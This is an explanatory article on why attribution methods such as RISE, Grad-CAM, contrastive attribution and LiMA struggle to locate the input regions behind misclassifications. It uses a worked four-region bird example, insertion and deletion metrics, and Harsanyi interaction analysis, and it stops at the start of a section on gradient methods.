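# Why attribution methods struggle to locate the input regions behind a model's wrong predictions

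## What attribution measures and how a wrong prediction complicates it

An attribution method scores or ranks the parts of an input by their effect on a chosen output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or groups of pixels, and the output is usually the score of one class, such as "goldfish". Researchers often draw the result as a heat map over the image. They use the maps to check whether a model relies on the object in a photo or on its surroundings, and to look for the source of mistakes. The second use, attribution on an input that the model got wrong, is called failure attribution.

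In an early example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a standard network wrongly detected a cow in a photo of several sheep. The attribution map for "cow" put most of the weight on the one black sheep, and Petsiuk et al. suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. Such a map only relates inputs to outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, notes that attribution indicates which features matter for a prediction but not how the model processes them. It also notes that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

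### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, amounts to 150,528 of them, three per pixel. The network transforms this array layer by layer and ends with one raw number $z_c$ for each class $c$ that it can name. ImageNet, the photo collection behind many of the experiments in this field, has 1,000 classes. The softmax function then converts the raw numbers into probabilities:

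$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. Models such as CLIP are trained on pairs of images and captions. Unlike standard classifiers, they compute the raw score for each class by encoding the image and the class name as vectors and measuring how closely the two align.

The class probabilities sum to one, so the true class's probability can rise either because the image shows more evidence for that class or because something that favoured another class is gone.

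Every attribution also needs a target class, the class whose score it explains. The predicted class is the obvious choice when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong, the target could be either the predicted class or the true class.

### Regions and baselines

Many methods first divide the image into regions and score those instead of single pixels. The simplest regions are square patches. Superpixel algorithms such as SLICO group pixels with similar characteristics, and Segment Anything, a segmentation model, divides the image into meaningful pieces such as objects and their parts. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced LiMA in *Less is More*. This attribution method ranks regions by testing them on the model in growing sets, and it uses 49 superpixels per image by default. They found that Segment Anything sometimes produced regions so large that they mixed evidence for the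 class with evidence against it, which ranking the regions cannot separate. The same approach works for sound, where the regions are patches of a spectrogram.

Even 49 regions allow $2^{49}$ combinations of visible and hidden, about 563 trillion, so no method can try them all.

We could learn what a region does by removing it, but most networks expect a complete image, so something has to fill the gap. This filler is called the baseline, and it can be black pixels, the average colour, a blurred copy of the region, or noise. Let $f_c(S)$ be the score of class $c$ when only the regions in the set $S$ are visible and the baseline covers the rest. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this kind of function a value function and show how much attributions depend on its baseline. In their example, a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients,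 a standard method, gives each input half the credit against a baseline of (0, 0), but gives the second input all of it against a baseline of (1, 0). Both answers are valid because they compare the input with different baselines.

Masked images are also unlike most of what a network saw in training, and this alone can skew its predictions. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes this systematic skew, known as missingness bias. In tumour images, the skew persisted even when the masks spared the central patches most likely to contain the tumour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which ResNet-50, a convolutional network, assigned plausible but wrong labels to partly masked images. Vision transformers, which can drop the hidden patches from their input, still classified the same images correctly.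 This complicates failure attribution, because masking can cause a new error while someone is looking for the source of the original one.

### Attribution maps and the families of methods

An attribution map assigns one number to each pixel or region. In many methods, these numbers add up to the difference between the model's score on the input and its score on the baseline. Other methods only rank the regions by importance.

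*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into four families. Gradient methods compute how the target score responds to small changes in pixel values or in the network's internal signals. Perturbation methods hide parts of the image, often at random, and record how the score changes. Shapley methods estimate a region's marginal contribution, which is the change in score when it joins a set of other regions, averaged over all the orders in which the regions could appear. Search methods, such as LiMA, rank regions by testing sets of them directly on the model. PhaseWin, the method of Gu and colleagues, is also a search method and aims to reach a similar ranking with fewer runs of the model. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) places search methods at the end of a longer shift from heat maps that merely look plausible to rankings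 that researchers can check by replaying them on the model.

### Three ways to grade a ranking

There is no ground truth for checking attribution maps, and human judgement is a poor substitute. Petsiuk and colleagues pointed out that a classifier may recognise a car by the road under it, in which case a person comparing the map with the car's outline would mark a correct map as wrong. They proposed two automatic tests instead, insertion and deletion.

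Let a ranking put the $N$ regions in the order $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$, let $S_t$ be the first $t$ of them, and let $a_t$ be the fraction of the image that they cover, with $a_0 = 0$ and $a_N = 1$. The Insertion score starts from an image made only of baseline, reveals the regions from highest to lowest rank, and takes the area under the curve of the target score:

$$\text{Ins} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} (a_t - a_{t-1})\,\frac{f_c(S_t) + f_c(S_{t-1})}{2}$$

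Higher is better, since a good ranking recovers the score early. The Deletion score runs the other way. It starts from the full image and hides the regions in the same order, so the visible set after $t$ steps is everything outside $S_t$, written $V \setminus S_t$, where $V$ is the set of all regions:

$$\text{Del} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} (a_t - a_{t-1})\,\frac{f_c(V \setminus S_t) + f_c(V \setminus S_{t-1})}{2}$$

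Here lower is better, since hiding the important regions first should make the score collapse.

The third measure arose specifically for errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, an earlier conference paper with the same main title as the LiMA paper, took 400 misclassified photos from a collection of 200 bird species. They recorded the highest score that the true class reached while a method revealed its top-ranked regions, up to a limit $k$ on the share of the image:

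$$H_k = \max_{t:\, a_t \le k} f_c(S_t)$$

The average highest confidence is the mean of $H_k$ over all inputs, and papers report it for limits such as 25% and 100%. If $H_k$ is above 0.5 for an image, the true class must have become the prediction, because every other class then scores below 0.5. When the limit is 100%, $H_k$ can never fall below the true class's score on the full image, however poor the ranking.

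All these numbers depend on the choice of baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) computed Deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They proved that this happens even for a linear model, where black pixels favour one group of methods and added noise favours another. Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the training distribution. None of the existing baselines they tested both removed the information in a region and kept the image close to that distribution.

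### A constructed example with four regions

This invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A photo of a bird has four equal-sized regions: the head (A), the wing (B) and two patches of background (D1 and D2). The model's scores depend only on how many bird parts are visible and whether any background is visible.

| Visible bird parts | True class, no background | Wrong class, no background | True class, D1 or D2 or both visible | Wrong class, D1 or D2 or both visible |
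|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A or B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Many other classes share the remaining probability, and none of them ranks first while any region is visible. On the full photo, the true class scores 0.2 and the wrong class 0.7, so the model misclassifies the bird. Hiding only one background patch leaves the scores unchanged because the other patch is still visible. Hiding both raises the true class to 0.9 and lowers the wrong class to 0.05, which corrects the prediction.

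Real errors can look much like this. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026), which explains predictions with short phrases instead of regions, includes a photo of a jay that a model mistook for a little blue heron. The phrases explaining this error included "wetland habitat", and most of the training photos of little blue herons show the birds in wetlands. This is consistent with the model relying on the background, but the phrase alone does not establish that it did.

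With the true class as the target, three possible rankings of the four regions earn these grades:

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Highest confidence, whole image allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D1, D2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| A, D1, B, D2 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.4 |
| D1, D2, A, B | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.2 |

Revealing A, then B, then the patches reproduces the first row. The true-class score runs 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, which gives an area of 0.40 and a peak of 0.9 with half the photo showing. The fall after the peak is typical of an error like this one. The model misclassifies the full image, so under a successful ranking the true-class score has to rise above its final value and then fall back to it.

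The second ranking places one background patch between the head and the wing, and it never produces the combination that corrects the prediction. Insertion falls by half and the highest confidence by more than half. Deletion barely changes, from 0.05 to 0.075, because the true class's score starts at 0.2 and can't fall much further. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues drop Deletion on misclassified inputs because the initial scores are already very low.

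Gu and colleagues kept Deletion, and their results show the effect of the low starting point. Across eight methods on CLIP, Deletion scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.50 on correctly classified images, but only from 0.02 to 0.10 on 2,000 misclassified images with the true class as the target. The methods still ranked almost the same as under Insertion, with only two adjacent methods swapping places. Deletion therefore carries some information on errors, though leaving it out probably makes little difference to a comparison of methods. Without it, the comparison rests on Insertion and average highest confidence, which can both depend heavily on images that are mostly baseline, where a network's output is least trustworthy.

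### The problem with misclassified inputs

The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues lists difficulty with wrong predictions as one of two weaknesses of existing attribution methods. Asking a method to explain the true class does not limit the response to the wrong class, they argue, so the highlighted regions may still support the wrong answer. In the constructed photo, a map that highlights A, B and D1 covers all the evidence for the true class, but a model given only those three regions still scores the wrong class higher, by 0.7 to 0.2.

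Chen and colleagues search for regions that raise the true class's score as far as possible. They treat the highlighted part of the map as the reason the model can get the answer right and the dark part as the cause of the error, whereas in the sheep example the highlighted part was the suspected cause. Their reading works for the constructed photo, where the dark part is D1 and D2, but only if the method ranks A and B first. A method that fails to find A and B will identify the wrong regions as the cause.

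Low scores on misclassified images would not by themselves prove that methods fail in this way, because every Insertion curve has to end at the true class's score on the full image, which is low. Comparing different rankings of the same image's regions gives better evidence. On the misclassified CLIP images of Gu and colleagues, RISE, the random-masking method of Petsiuk and colleagues, reached an average Insertion score of 0.20 for the true class. A greedy search, which adds at each step the region that most improves its objective, reached 0.48. At least by this measure, much better rankings existed than the ones RISE found.

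The LiMA paper offers a different explanation from the 2024 one. In it, Chen and colleagues blame regions that strongly influence the wrong decision and so create complex interactions, meaning that the effect of one region depends on which others are visible. D1 and D2 are regions of this kind. Adding the wing to the head raises the true-class score by 0.5 when the background is hidden but by only 0.1 when a patch of it is visible, so the wing has no single importance value to show on a map. In a revised version of the paper, they treat the link between these interactions and LiMA's advantage on wrong predictions as a hypothesis, which their measurements "motivate, but do not prove".

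## Explaining the wrong class, the true class or the difference between them

Someone who wants to explain an error can ask which regions support the wrong class, which support the true class, or which account for the difference between the two classes' scores. The attribution method has a different target for each question and can highlight different regions.

In the constructed bird photo, only the background affects the wrong class's score, so a map for the wrong class should show D1 and D2 and leave out the bird. A map for the true class should show the head and the wing, which raise that class's score, and mark D1 and D2 as suppressing regions, which lower it.

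The balance between the classes can depend on a region that neither single-class map ranks first. Suppose a simpler model computes each class's raw score by adding up fixed contributions from three regions:

| Region | Wrong class | True class | Wrong minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wing | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Background | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The body contributes the most to both classes, so it ranks highest in both maps. But it raises both scores equally, so it doesn't cause the error. The background does, because without it the true class would outscore the wrong class 4 to 3.

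The wrong class is the model's prediction, so explaining it requires no label. Explaining the true class or the difference requires the right answer, which is only available for labelled data such as a test set. Without a label, we could compare the model's top two classes, but the runner-up is not always the true class.

### Why the maps for two classes overlap

In this table, the body ranks highest on the map for the true class but supports the wrong class just as strongly, which illustrates the objection Chen and colleagues raised to such maps in 2024.

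Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, use a linear model to show that a single-class attribution map can change while the prediction stays the same. The raw score of class $c$ is $z_c = \sum_i \beta_{c,i}\,x_i$, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\beta_{c,i}$ is its weight. The usual attribution for the feature is $\beta_{c,i}\,x_i$. Adding the same number $\delta$ to this feature's weight for every class shifts all the raw scores by $\delta x_i$ but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between raw scores. The feature's attribution for each class also shifts by $\delta x_i$, and $\delta$ can be any number. Subtracting one class's attribution from another's removes this arbitrary part.

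Deep classifiers usually end in a linear layer, so they have the same problem. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes it for Grad-CAM, which builds its map from a gradient-weighted sum of the network's internal feature maps. When Grad-CAM uses the last layer before the classifier, these weights are proportional to the classifier's weights for the target class, so two classes with similar classifier weights get similar maps. On a photo of a blue grosbeak, the map for the true class was nearly identical to the map for the grandala, another blue bird. The blue body raises both scores, and the species differ mainly in wing colour.

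### Contrastive attribution

Contrastive attribution avoids this overlap by explaining the difference between two class scores. For an error with wrong class $w$ and true class $t$, the target is

$$\Delta(x) = z_w(x) - z_t(x) = \log\frac{p_w(x)}{p_t(x)}$$

The second equality holds because the two softmax probabilities share a denominator, which cancels. $\Delta$ is positive exactly when the model ranks the wrong class above the true one. Regions with positive attribution push towards the error, and those with negative attribution push against it.

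The idea draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's 1990 work on contrastive explanation. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" An early version for image classifiers, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), computes one map for the predicted class and another for an artificial class that represents its opposite, then subtracts the second from the first.

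Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply maps instead. They look for regions that are informative about the predicted class but not about a "counter class" that the user chooses. On an error, the user could choose the true class. If $a_w$ and $a_t$ are the maps for the two classes, the combined map at location $i$ is

$$d_i = a_{w,i}\,\left(\max_j a_{t,j} - a_{t,i}\right)\,a_{s,i}$$

The middle factor is large where the true class has little support. The last factor, $a_s$, shows where the classifier is confident. Wang and Vasconcelos added it because maps for similar classes cover much of the same object, so the first two factors alone can't isolate small differences.

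Subtracting two finished maps can also give a different result from explaining the difference directly. Grad-CAM normally ends by setting negative values to zero. Suppose a location has a value of −1 for the wrong class and −3 for the true class. Both finished maps show zero there, so their difference is zero, although the location favours the wrong class by 2. Finer-CAM, by Zhang and colleagues, subtracts before it removes negative values. It gives feature map $k$ the weight $\alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$, where $c$ is the target class, $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison (0.6 by default). Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisier results.

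With more than two plausible classes, we also have to choose what to compare the target with. Subtracting the average of all the other classes hardly changes the map when there are 200 classes, and subtracting only the strongest rival ignores the rest. Wang and Wang weight each rival by its share of the probability outside the target class. If $\phi_i^c$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for the raw score of class $c$, their version for the true class is

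$$\phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

For gradients, this is the same as explaining the probability $p_t$ instead of the raw score $z_t$, apart from a scaling factor. The derivative of $p_t$ is $p_t(1-p_t)$ with respect to $z_t$ and $-p_t p_s$ with respect to the raw score of a rival $s$. Dividing both by $p_t(1-p_t)$ gives the weights 1 and $-\alpha_s$.

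On the full constructed photo, the true class has a probability of 0.2 and the wrong class 0.7, so the wrong class gets a weight of $0.7/0.8 = 0.875$. A gradient map for the true class's probability is therefore already mostly a comparison with the wrong class, and the 2024 objection applies much more strongly to maps of raw scores.

### Tests on image classifiers

Wang and Wang tested their version on five datasets of similar-looking classes, such as bird species and car models. They used images whose second most likely class had a probability above 10%, kept only the regions that a map marked as positive for a class, and blurred the rest. On the bird photos, the second most likely class initially had 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. Keeping only its positive regions raised this share to 41% with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 78% with the contrastive version.

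Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the bird experiment and got 46% and 76%. They considered the advantage unsurprising, since the contrastive version follows the gradient of the probability and the test measures that probability. The contrast added little when one class dominated. On images where the runner-up was below 10%, keeping the top class's positive regions gave that class a probability of about 98% with either version. They suggest that comparing the correct class with the predicted one could still help on errors, but leave this to future work. Both experiments selected images for which the model gave two classes substantial probability, whether or not its answer was right, so they are only indirect evidence about errors.

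The choice of measure also affects how Finer-CAM compares with Grad-CAM. On photos of 525 bird species, Finer-CAM's Deletion score was 0.076, hardly better than Grad-CAM's 0.079. Deletion tracks only the target class's score, so it doesn't show whether a similar class's score fell as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore hid the 5% of pixels each method ranked highest and measured how much further the target class's score fell than its closest rival's. The difference was 0.192 for Finer-CAM and 0.174 for Grad-CAM, and the gain was modest but consistent across their datasets.

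### Contrastive attribution on language-model failures

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from its whole vocabulary, so the question "why this token?" could involve a comparison with any of the others. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that naming one alternative makes the question easier to answer, and they adapt three existing attribution methods to do so. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) had already compared a predicted label with an alternative one in text classifiers.

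In April 2026, Tan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the approach specifically to failures. They collected wrong answers from small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Model size (parameters) | Failures collected | Share suitable for attribution | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.6 billion | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
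| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 4 billion | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.6 billion | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Coding | 0.6 billion | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

For each failure, four other language models proposed the first token at which the answer went wrong, and people checked any token that at least two of them proposed. Tan and colleagues then looked for an alternative token that would have led the model to a correct answer. They also required the wrong token's raw score to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable. Of the IFEval and GAIA2 failures that were excluded, most had no single replacement token that corrected the answer.

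The attribution target is the raw score of the wrong token minus that of the alternative. Tan and colleagues traced this difference back to the input with AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts at the output and divides the difference among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the input tokens. Tokens with positive values favoured the error, and those with negative values favoured the alternative.

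In one IFEval case, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the error, but its attribution was not negative in this model, while it was clearly negative in the 4-billion-parameter model. Giving a relevant token too little weight was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In some failures, especially in coding and tool use, the model also gave irrelevant tokens too much weight.

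Input attribution alone revealed such a pattern in most of the suitable cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but not on MATH. An appendix covers 57 cases from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. Input attribution gave no clue in 23 of them and gave one in the other 34 (60%). These counts don't fit the table well, since its percentages imply about 145 suitable cases on those benchmarks.

The 60% also depends on human judgement about what counts as a visible explanation. Two annotators at first agreed on only 47% of the EvalPlus cases they both labelled, and on 88% after discussing the categories. More importantly, the figure covers only failures that one token could have fixed, so it is not the share of all language-model failures that attribution can explain.

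In a separate test that did not depend on the annotators, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the model stopped predicting the wrong token. With AttnLRP, this took an average of 1.7 tokens and succeeded every time. A plain gradient method needed 3.7 and failed in about 3% of cases. The tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest clearly affected the error, but masking them does not guarantee that the model will predict a correct token.

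### What changing the target cannot fix

Even the best choice of target can leave the source of an error hidden. These are the scores in the constructed photo after hiding different regions:

| Hidden regions | Wrong class | True class | Wrong minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D1 or D2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D1 and D2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.85 |

Hiding either background patch alone changes neither class score, so it can't change their difference. A method that hides one region at a time would therefore give both patches zero importance under all three targets, even though hiding them together corrects the prediction. Only the head and the wing would appear to matter, and both would count against the error.

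Results on real images also suggest that the target is only part of the problem. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the gap between RISE and greedy search appeared both when the target was the true class and when it was the wrong class. However, both targets were class probabilities, which already respond to rival classes.

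## How regions interact in a misclassified input

In the constructed bird photo, the effect of hiding one background patch depends on whether the other is also hidden. This dependence is called an interaction, and it can be measured with a short formula.

### The interaction between two regions

Let $S$ be a set of visible regions, and let $i$ and $j$ be two regions outside it. Their interaction for class $c$ is

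$$I_{ij}(S) = f_c(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f_c(S \cup \{i\}) - f_c(S \cup \{j\}) + f_c(S)$$

This is the marginal contribution of $i$ when $j$ is visible, minus its marginal contribution when $j$ is hidden. If the effects of the two regions simply add up, the interaction is zero. The true-class scores in the constructed photo give these values:

| Pair | Already visible | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
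| A and B | Nothing | 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0 | +0.1 |
| A and B | D1 | 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 | 0 |
| A and D1 | B | 0.2 − 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.4 | −0.4 |
| D1 and D2 | A and B | 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.9 | +0.7 |

The head (A) and the wing (B) show synergy. Each adds 0.4 alone, but together they add 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra 0.1 disappears once a background patch is visible. The head and D1 interfere, meaning that the head adds less once D1 is visible.

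The largest interaction is between the two background patches, whose effects are redundant. With the whole bird visible, revealing either patch lowers the true-class score by 0.7, and revealing the other as well lowers it no further. If their effects were additive, the score would fall by 1.4, so the interaction is positive even though each patch lowers the score. A positive interaction can therefore mean either that two helpful regions reinforce each other or that two suppressing regions duplicate each other, and only the regions' marginal contributions distinguish these cases.

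Interactions also depend on whether the score is a raw score or a probability. In the earlier table of body, wing and background, the regions' contributions to the raw score simply add, so no two regions interact. Converting the scores to probabilities creates an interaction. If the model has only those two classes, the true class has a probability of 0.50 with neither the wing nor the background visible, 0.73 with the wing, 0.12 with the background and 0.27 with both. The interaction is 0.27 − 0.73 − 0.12 + 0.50, or about −0.08.

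### Splitting a score into interactions

Three or more regions can also have a joint effect that no pair of them has. The Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced for cooperative games in 1963, extends the pairwise formula to sets of any size:

$$H(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f_c(T)$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of regions in $S$. The dividend of a single region is its effect when nothing else is visible, and the dividend of a pair is the pair's interaction when nothing else is visible. For any masked image, the model's score is the sum of the dividends of all the sets that are fully visible.

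*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao et al., 2023) interprets each dividend as an AND pattern, which takes effect only when every region in the set is visible. In one example, a network classifies 3D shapes of motorbikes. The light and front wheel together usually raised its score, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually lowered it.

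In the constructed photo, D1 has a dividend of zero for the true class, because a background patch alone leaves that class's score at 0. D1 suppresses the true class only in combination with parts of the bird, with a dividend of −0.3 for D1 and the head and the same for D1 and the wing. The +0.7 interaction between D1 and D2 also comes entirely from larger sets. The pair itself has a dividend of zero, while adding either the head or the wing gives a set with a dividend of 0.3, and the set of all four regions has a dividend of 0.1.

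Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, arrive at the same quantities from calculus. They write the network's output as a Taylor expansion around the baseline, a sum of terms built from its derivatives. Terms that involve one input make up its independent effect, and terms that involve several inputs make up their interaction effect. Deng and colleagues proved that the interaction effect of a set equals its Harsanyi dividend. Their example is a model that recognises a study room from the objects in it, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0):

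$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects share an interaction effect of 2. An attribution map has only one number per object, so it has to divide the 2 among them. Deng and colleagues showed that fourteen attribution methods differ mainly in how they divide such effects. They argue that a faithful method should divide the whole interaction among the inputs involved and give none of it to other inputs, but this rule doesn't determine how much each input involved should get.

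How a method divides a joint effect between regions affects its explanation of a failure. The head and D1, which is part of the background, have a joint effect of −0.3 on the true class. Assigning this effect to D1 makes the background appear to suppress the true class, while assigning it to the head just makes the head look less useful.

### Whether errors involve more interactions

Any function of visible and hidden regions splits exactly into Harsanyi dividends, because there are as many dividends as there are masked images. The split is informative about neural networks only if a few dividends account for most of the score. Ren and colleagues proved that this happens under three conditions:

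- Interactions above a certain size have no effect.
- The average score of the true class never falls as more of the input becomes visible.
- That average does not drop too sharply when parts of the input are hidden.

The second condition is doubtful for a misclassified image, because the full image gives the true class a low score. In the constructed photo, the average true-class score is 0 with no regions visible, 0.20 with one, 0.22 with two, 0.15 with three and 0.20 with all four. Ren and colleagues apply the condition to log-odds instead of probabilities, but a background that suppresses the true class makes the condition less likely to hold on either scale.

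They checked the condition on three language models with 1,000 sentences, treating ten words in each sentence as the inputs, which gives 1,024 possible sets of words. It held for 85% to 90% of the sentences, depending on the model. These sentences averaged 29 to 51 interactions that were at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. The remaining sentences had 43 to 80, still a small share of the 1,024. This is only weak evidence that errors might involve more interactions, because the counts varied widely between sentences and the comparison did not separate right predictions from wrong ones.

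Redundancy also inflates such counts. In the constructed photo, the wrong class scores 0.7 if any background is visible and 0.05 otherwise, which is an OR rule. Writing it with AND patterns takes three dividends: 0.65 for D1, 0.65 for D2 and −0.65 for the pair. With ten interchangeable patches, the same rule would take 1,023 dividends. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem for patches of blue sky and suggest treating them as a single concept. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) adds OR interactions to the AND ones, so a single term can describe the rule. Many AND interactions on an error may therefore just mean that the misleading background covers many regions.

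### LiMA's count of large drops

Chen and colleagues looked more directly for interactions between regions in misclassified images. In the April 2025 version of the LiMA paper, they defined a "strong interactive response" as a change of more than 0.5 in the model's response when one more region is revealed. They used ImageBind, a large model that represents images, sound and other kinds of data in one shared space. They took 1,000 images that it classified correctly and 1,000 that it misclassified, revealed the regions of each in LiMA's order, and counted the steps at which the response fell by more than 0.5.

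Such drops were more common on the misclassified images. Chen and colleagues concluded that strong interactions contribute to errors and that blocking the regions responsible can correct the prediction. They are more careful in the October 2026 revision, where they note that LiMA's lead over other methods is larger on misclassified bird photos than on correctly classified ones, and describe this only as consistent with the response changes they had analysed.

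A drop in the true-class score can't establish an interaction by itself, because it is one marginal contribution and an interaction is the difference between two. In the constructed photo, D1 interacts with the bird because revealing D1 after the bird lowers the true-class score by 0.7, while revealing it first changes nothing. A large drop in probability can also occur when the regions' raw scores add up. In a two-class model, a region that lowers the true class's log-odds by 4, whatever else is visible, cuts its probability from 0.88 to 0.12 when the log-odds start at 2.

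The number of large drops also depends on how a method ranks the regions. Revealing the photo's regions in the order A, B, D1, D2 produces one drop of more than 0.5. The orders A, D1, B, D2 and D1, D2, A, B produce none, although the model, the photo and the interactions are the same. A method that ranks the suppressing regions late will tend to record more large drops than one that ranks some of them early.

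### Why the curve has to fall on an error

The effect of the target class is harder to determine because Chen and colleagues do not say which target class they used for this count. They used the true class in their other failure experiments, and their remark about correcting the prediction is consistent with that choice.

If the target was the true class, the result is partly an artifact of the measurement. The true class has a low final score when the model is wrong, so any ranking that first raises this score must later lower it again. On a correctly classified image, the curve ends at the winning class's score, so it may not have to fall much.

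The LiMA paper's results on misclassified ImageNet photos give a rough idea of the size of this effect. For ImageBind, the true-class score falls by at least 0.41 on average from its peak to the end of LiMA's curve, where the whole image is visible. LiMA's average peak is 0.76. The average full-image score is at most 0.35, the lowest average peak among the methods, because no method's peak can be below the full-image score.

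The same calculation is possible for three kinds of curve using published results. Gu and colleagues applied greedy search to CLIP on 5,000 correctly classified images and 2,000 misclassified ones. For the misclassified images, they ran the search with the wrong class as the target and then with the true class.

| Images | Target class | Average peak | Average full-image score, at most | Average fall, at least |
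|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Predicted class | 0.971 | 0.908 | 0.063 |
| Misclassified | Wrong class | 0.893 | 0.690 | 0.203 |
| Misclassified | True class | 0.743 | 0.317 | 0.426 |

These are lower limits, but they are probably close to the real values, because the two weakest methods in each setting have nearly the same average peak. With either target, the fall appears to be larger on errors than on correct predictions, and on errors it appears to be about twice as large for the true class as for the wrong class. We should therefore expect more large drops on errors even if regions interact no more strongly there.

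However, the curve can reach the same low end point gradually or in one large drop. A total fall of 0.41 could be spread over 20 regions, with no single drop near 0.5. A drop of more than 0.5 means that one region undid most of the earlier rise, so the count gives some information about how concentrated the suppression is.

A better control would be correctly classified images with a losing class as the target, since those curves also have to end low. Researchers could also measure interactions directly at each large drop by hiding one of the earlier regions and revealing the suspected region again. This would show whether the drop depends on the earlier region, and it takes only two more runs of the model for each pair.

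### Model size, pretraining and Hypothesis 1

Chen and colleagues did a second count on 1,000 correctly classified images with three models, this time including changes of more than 0.5 in either direction. A large vision transformer (ViT-L) pretrained on web data had more of these changes than one pretrained on ImageNet, and ImageBind, an even larger model, had the most.

The two counts led to the paper's Hypothesis 1, which in its April 2025 wording is that larger models with more pretraining data have more complex interactions, and that LiMA's advantage over other methods is greater on such models, especially when the prediction is wrong. But three models are too few to separate the effects of size and training data. Counting changes in both directions also tends to give confident models higher counts, since a score that rises from near 0 to near 1 has more room for a large jump.

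The paper's Insertion scores on correctly classified ImageNet photos provide a partial check. This table compares LiMA with the best method by other researchers for each model:

| Model | Pretraining data | Best other method | LiMA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 0.618 | 0.741 | 20% |
| CLIP with ViT-L | Images and captions | 0.535 | 0.744 | 39% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.492 | 0.654 | 33% |
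| CLIP with ResNet-101 | Images and captions | 0.403 | 0.543 | 35% |
| ImageBind | Several kinds of data | 0.558 | 0.746 | 34% |

With ViT-L, the gain is about twice as large for the model pretrained on captions, which is consistent with the hypothesis. With ResNet-101, a smaller convolutional network, pretraining makes almost no difference. The gain doesn't clearly depend on model size either, since it is about the same on ImageBind as on ResNet-101 and smaller than on CLIP with ViT-L.

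LiMA outperformed the best other method by only 2% to 3% on two collections of face photos. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the faces being aligned, which they expect to reduce complex interactions. They report no count of large response changes for these photos, so they explain the small gain by assuming the hypothesized link between interactions and LiMA's advantage.

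## Why gradient-based methods miss the regions behind an error

Gradient methods usually need the least computation to attribute a prediction. They run the model once and then work backwards through its layers, which requires access to the model's internals. In the LiMA paper, Chen and colleagues argue that methods relying only on gradients measure the effect of each pixel individually and miss the pixels' collective effect. This is true of the plain gradient, but Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM have different weaknesses.

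### The plain gradient

The simplest map gives each pixel value $x_i$ the derivative of the target score:

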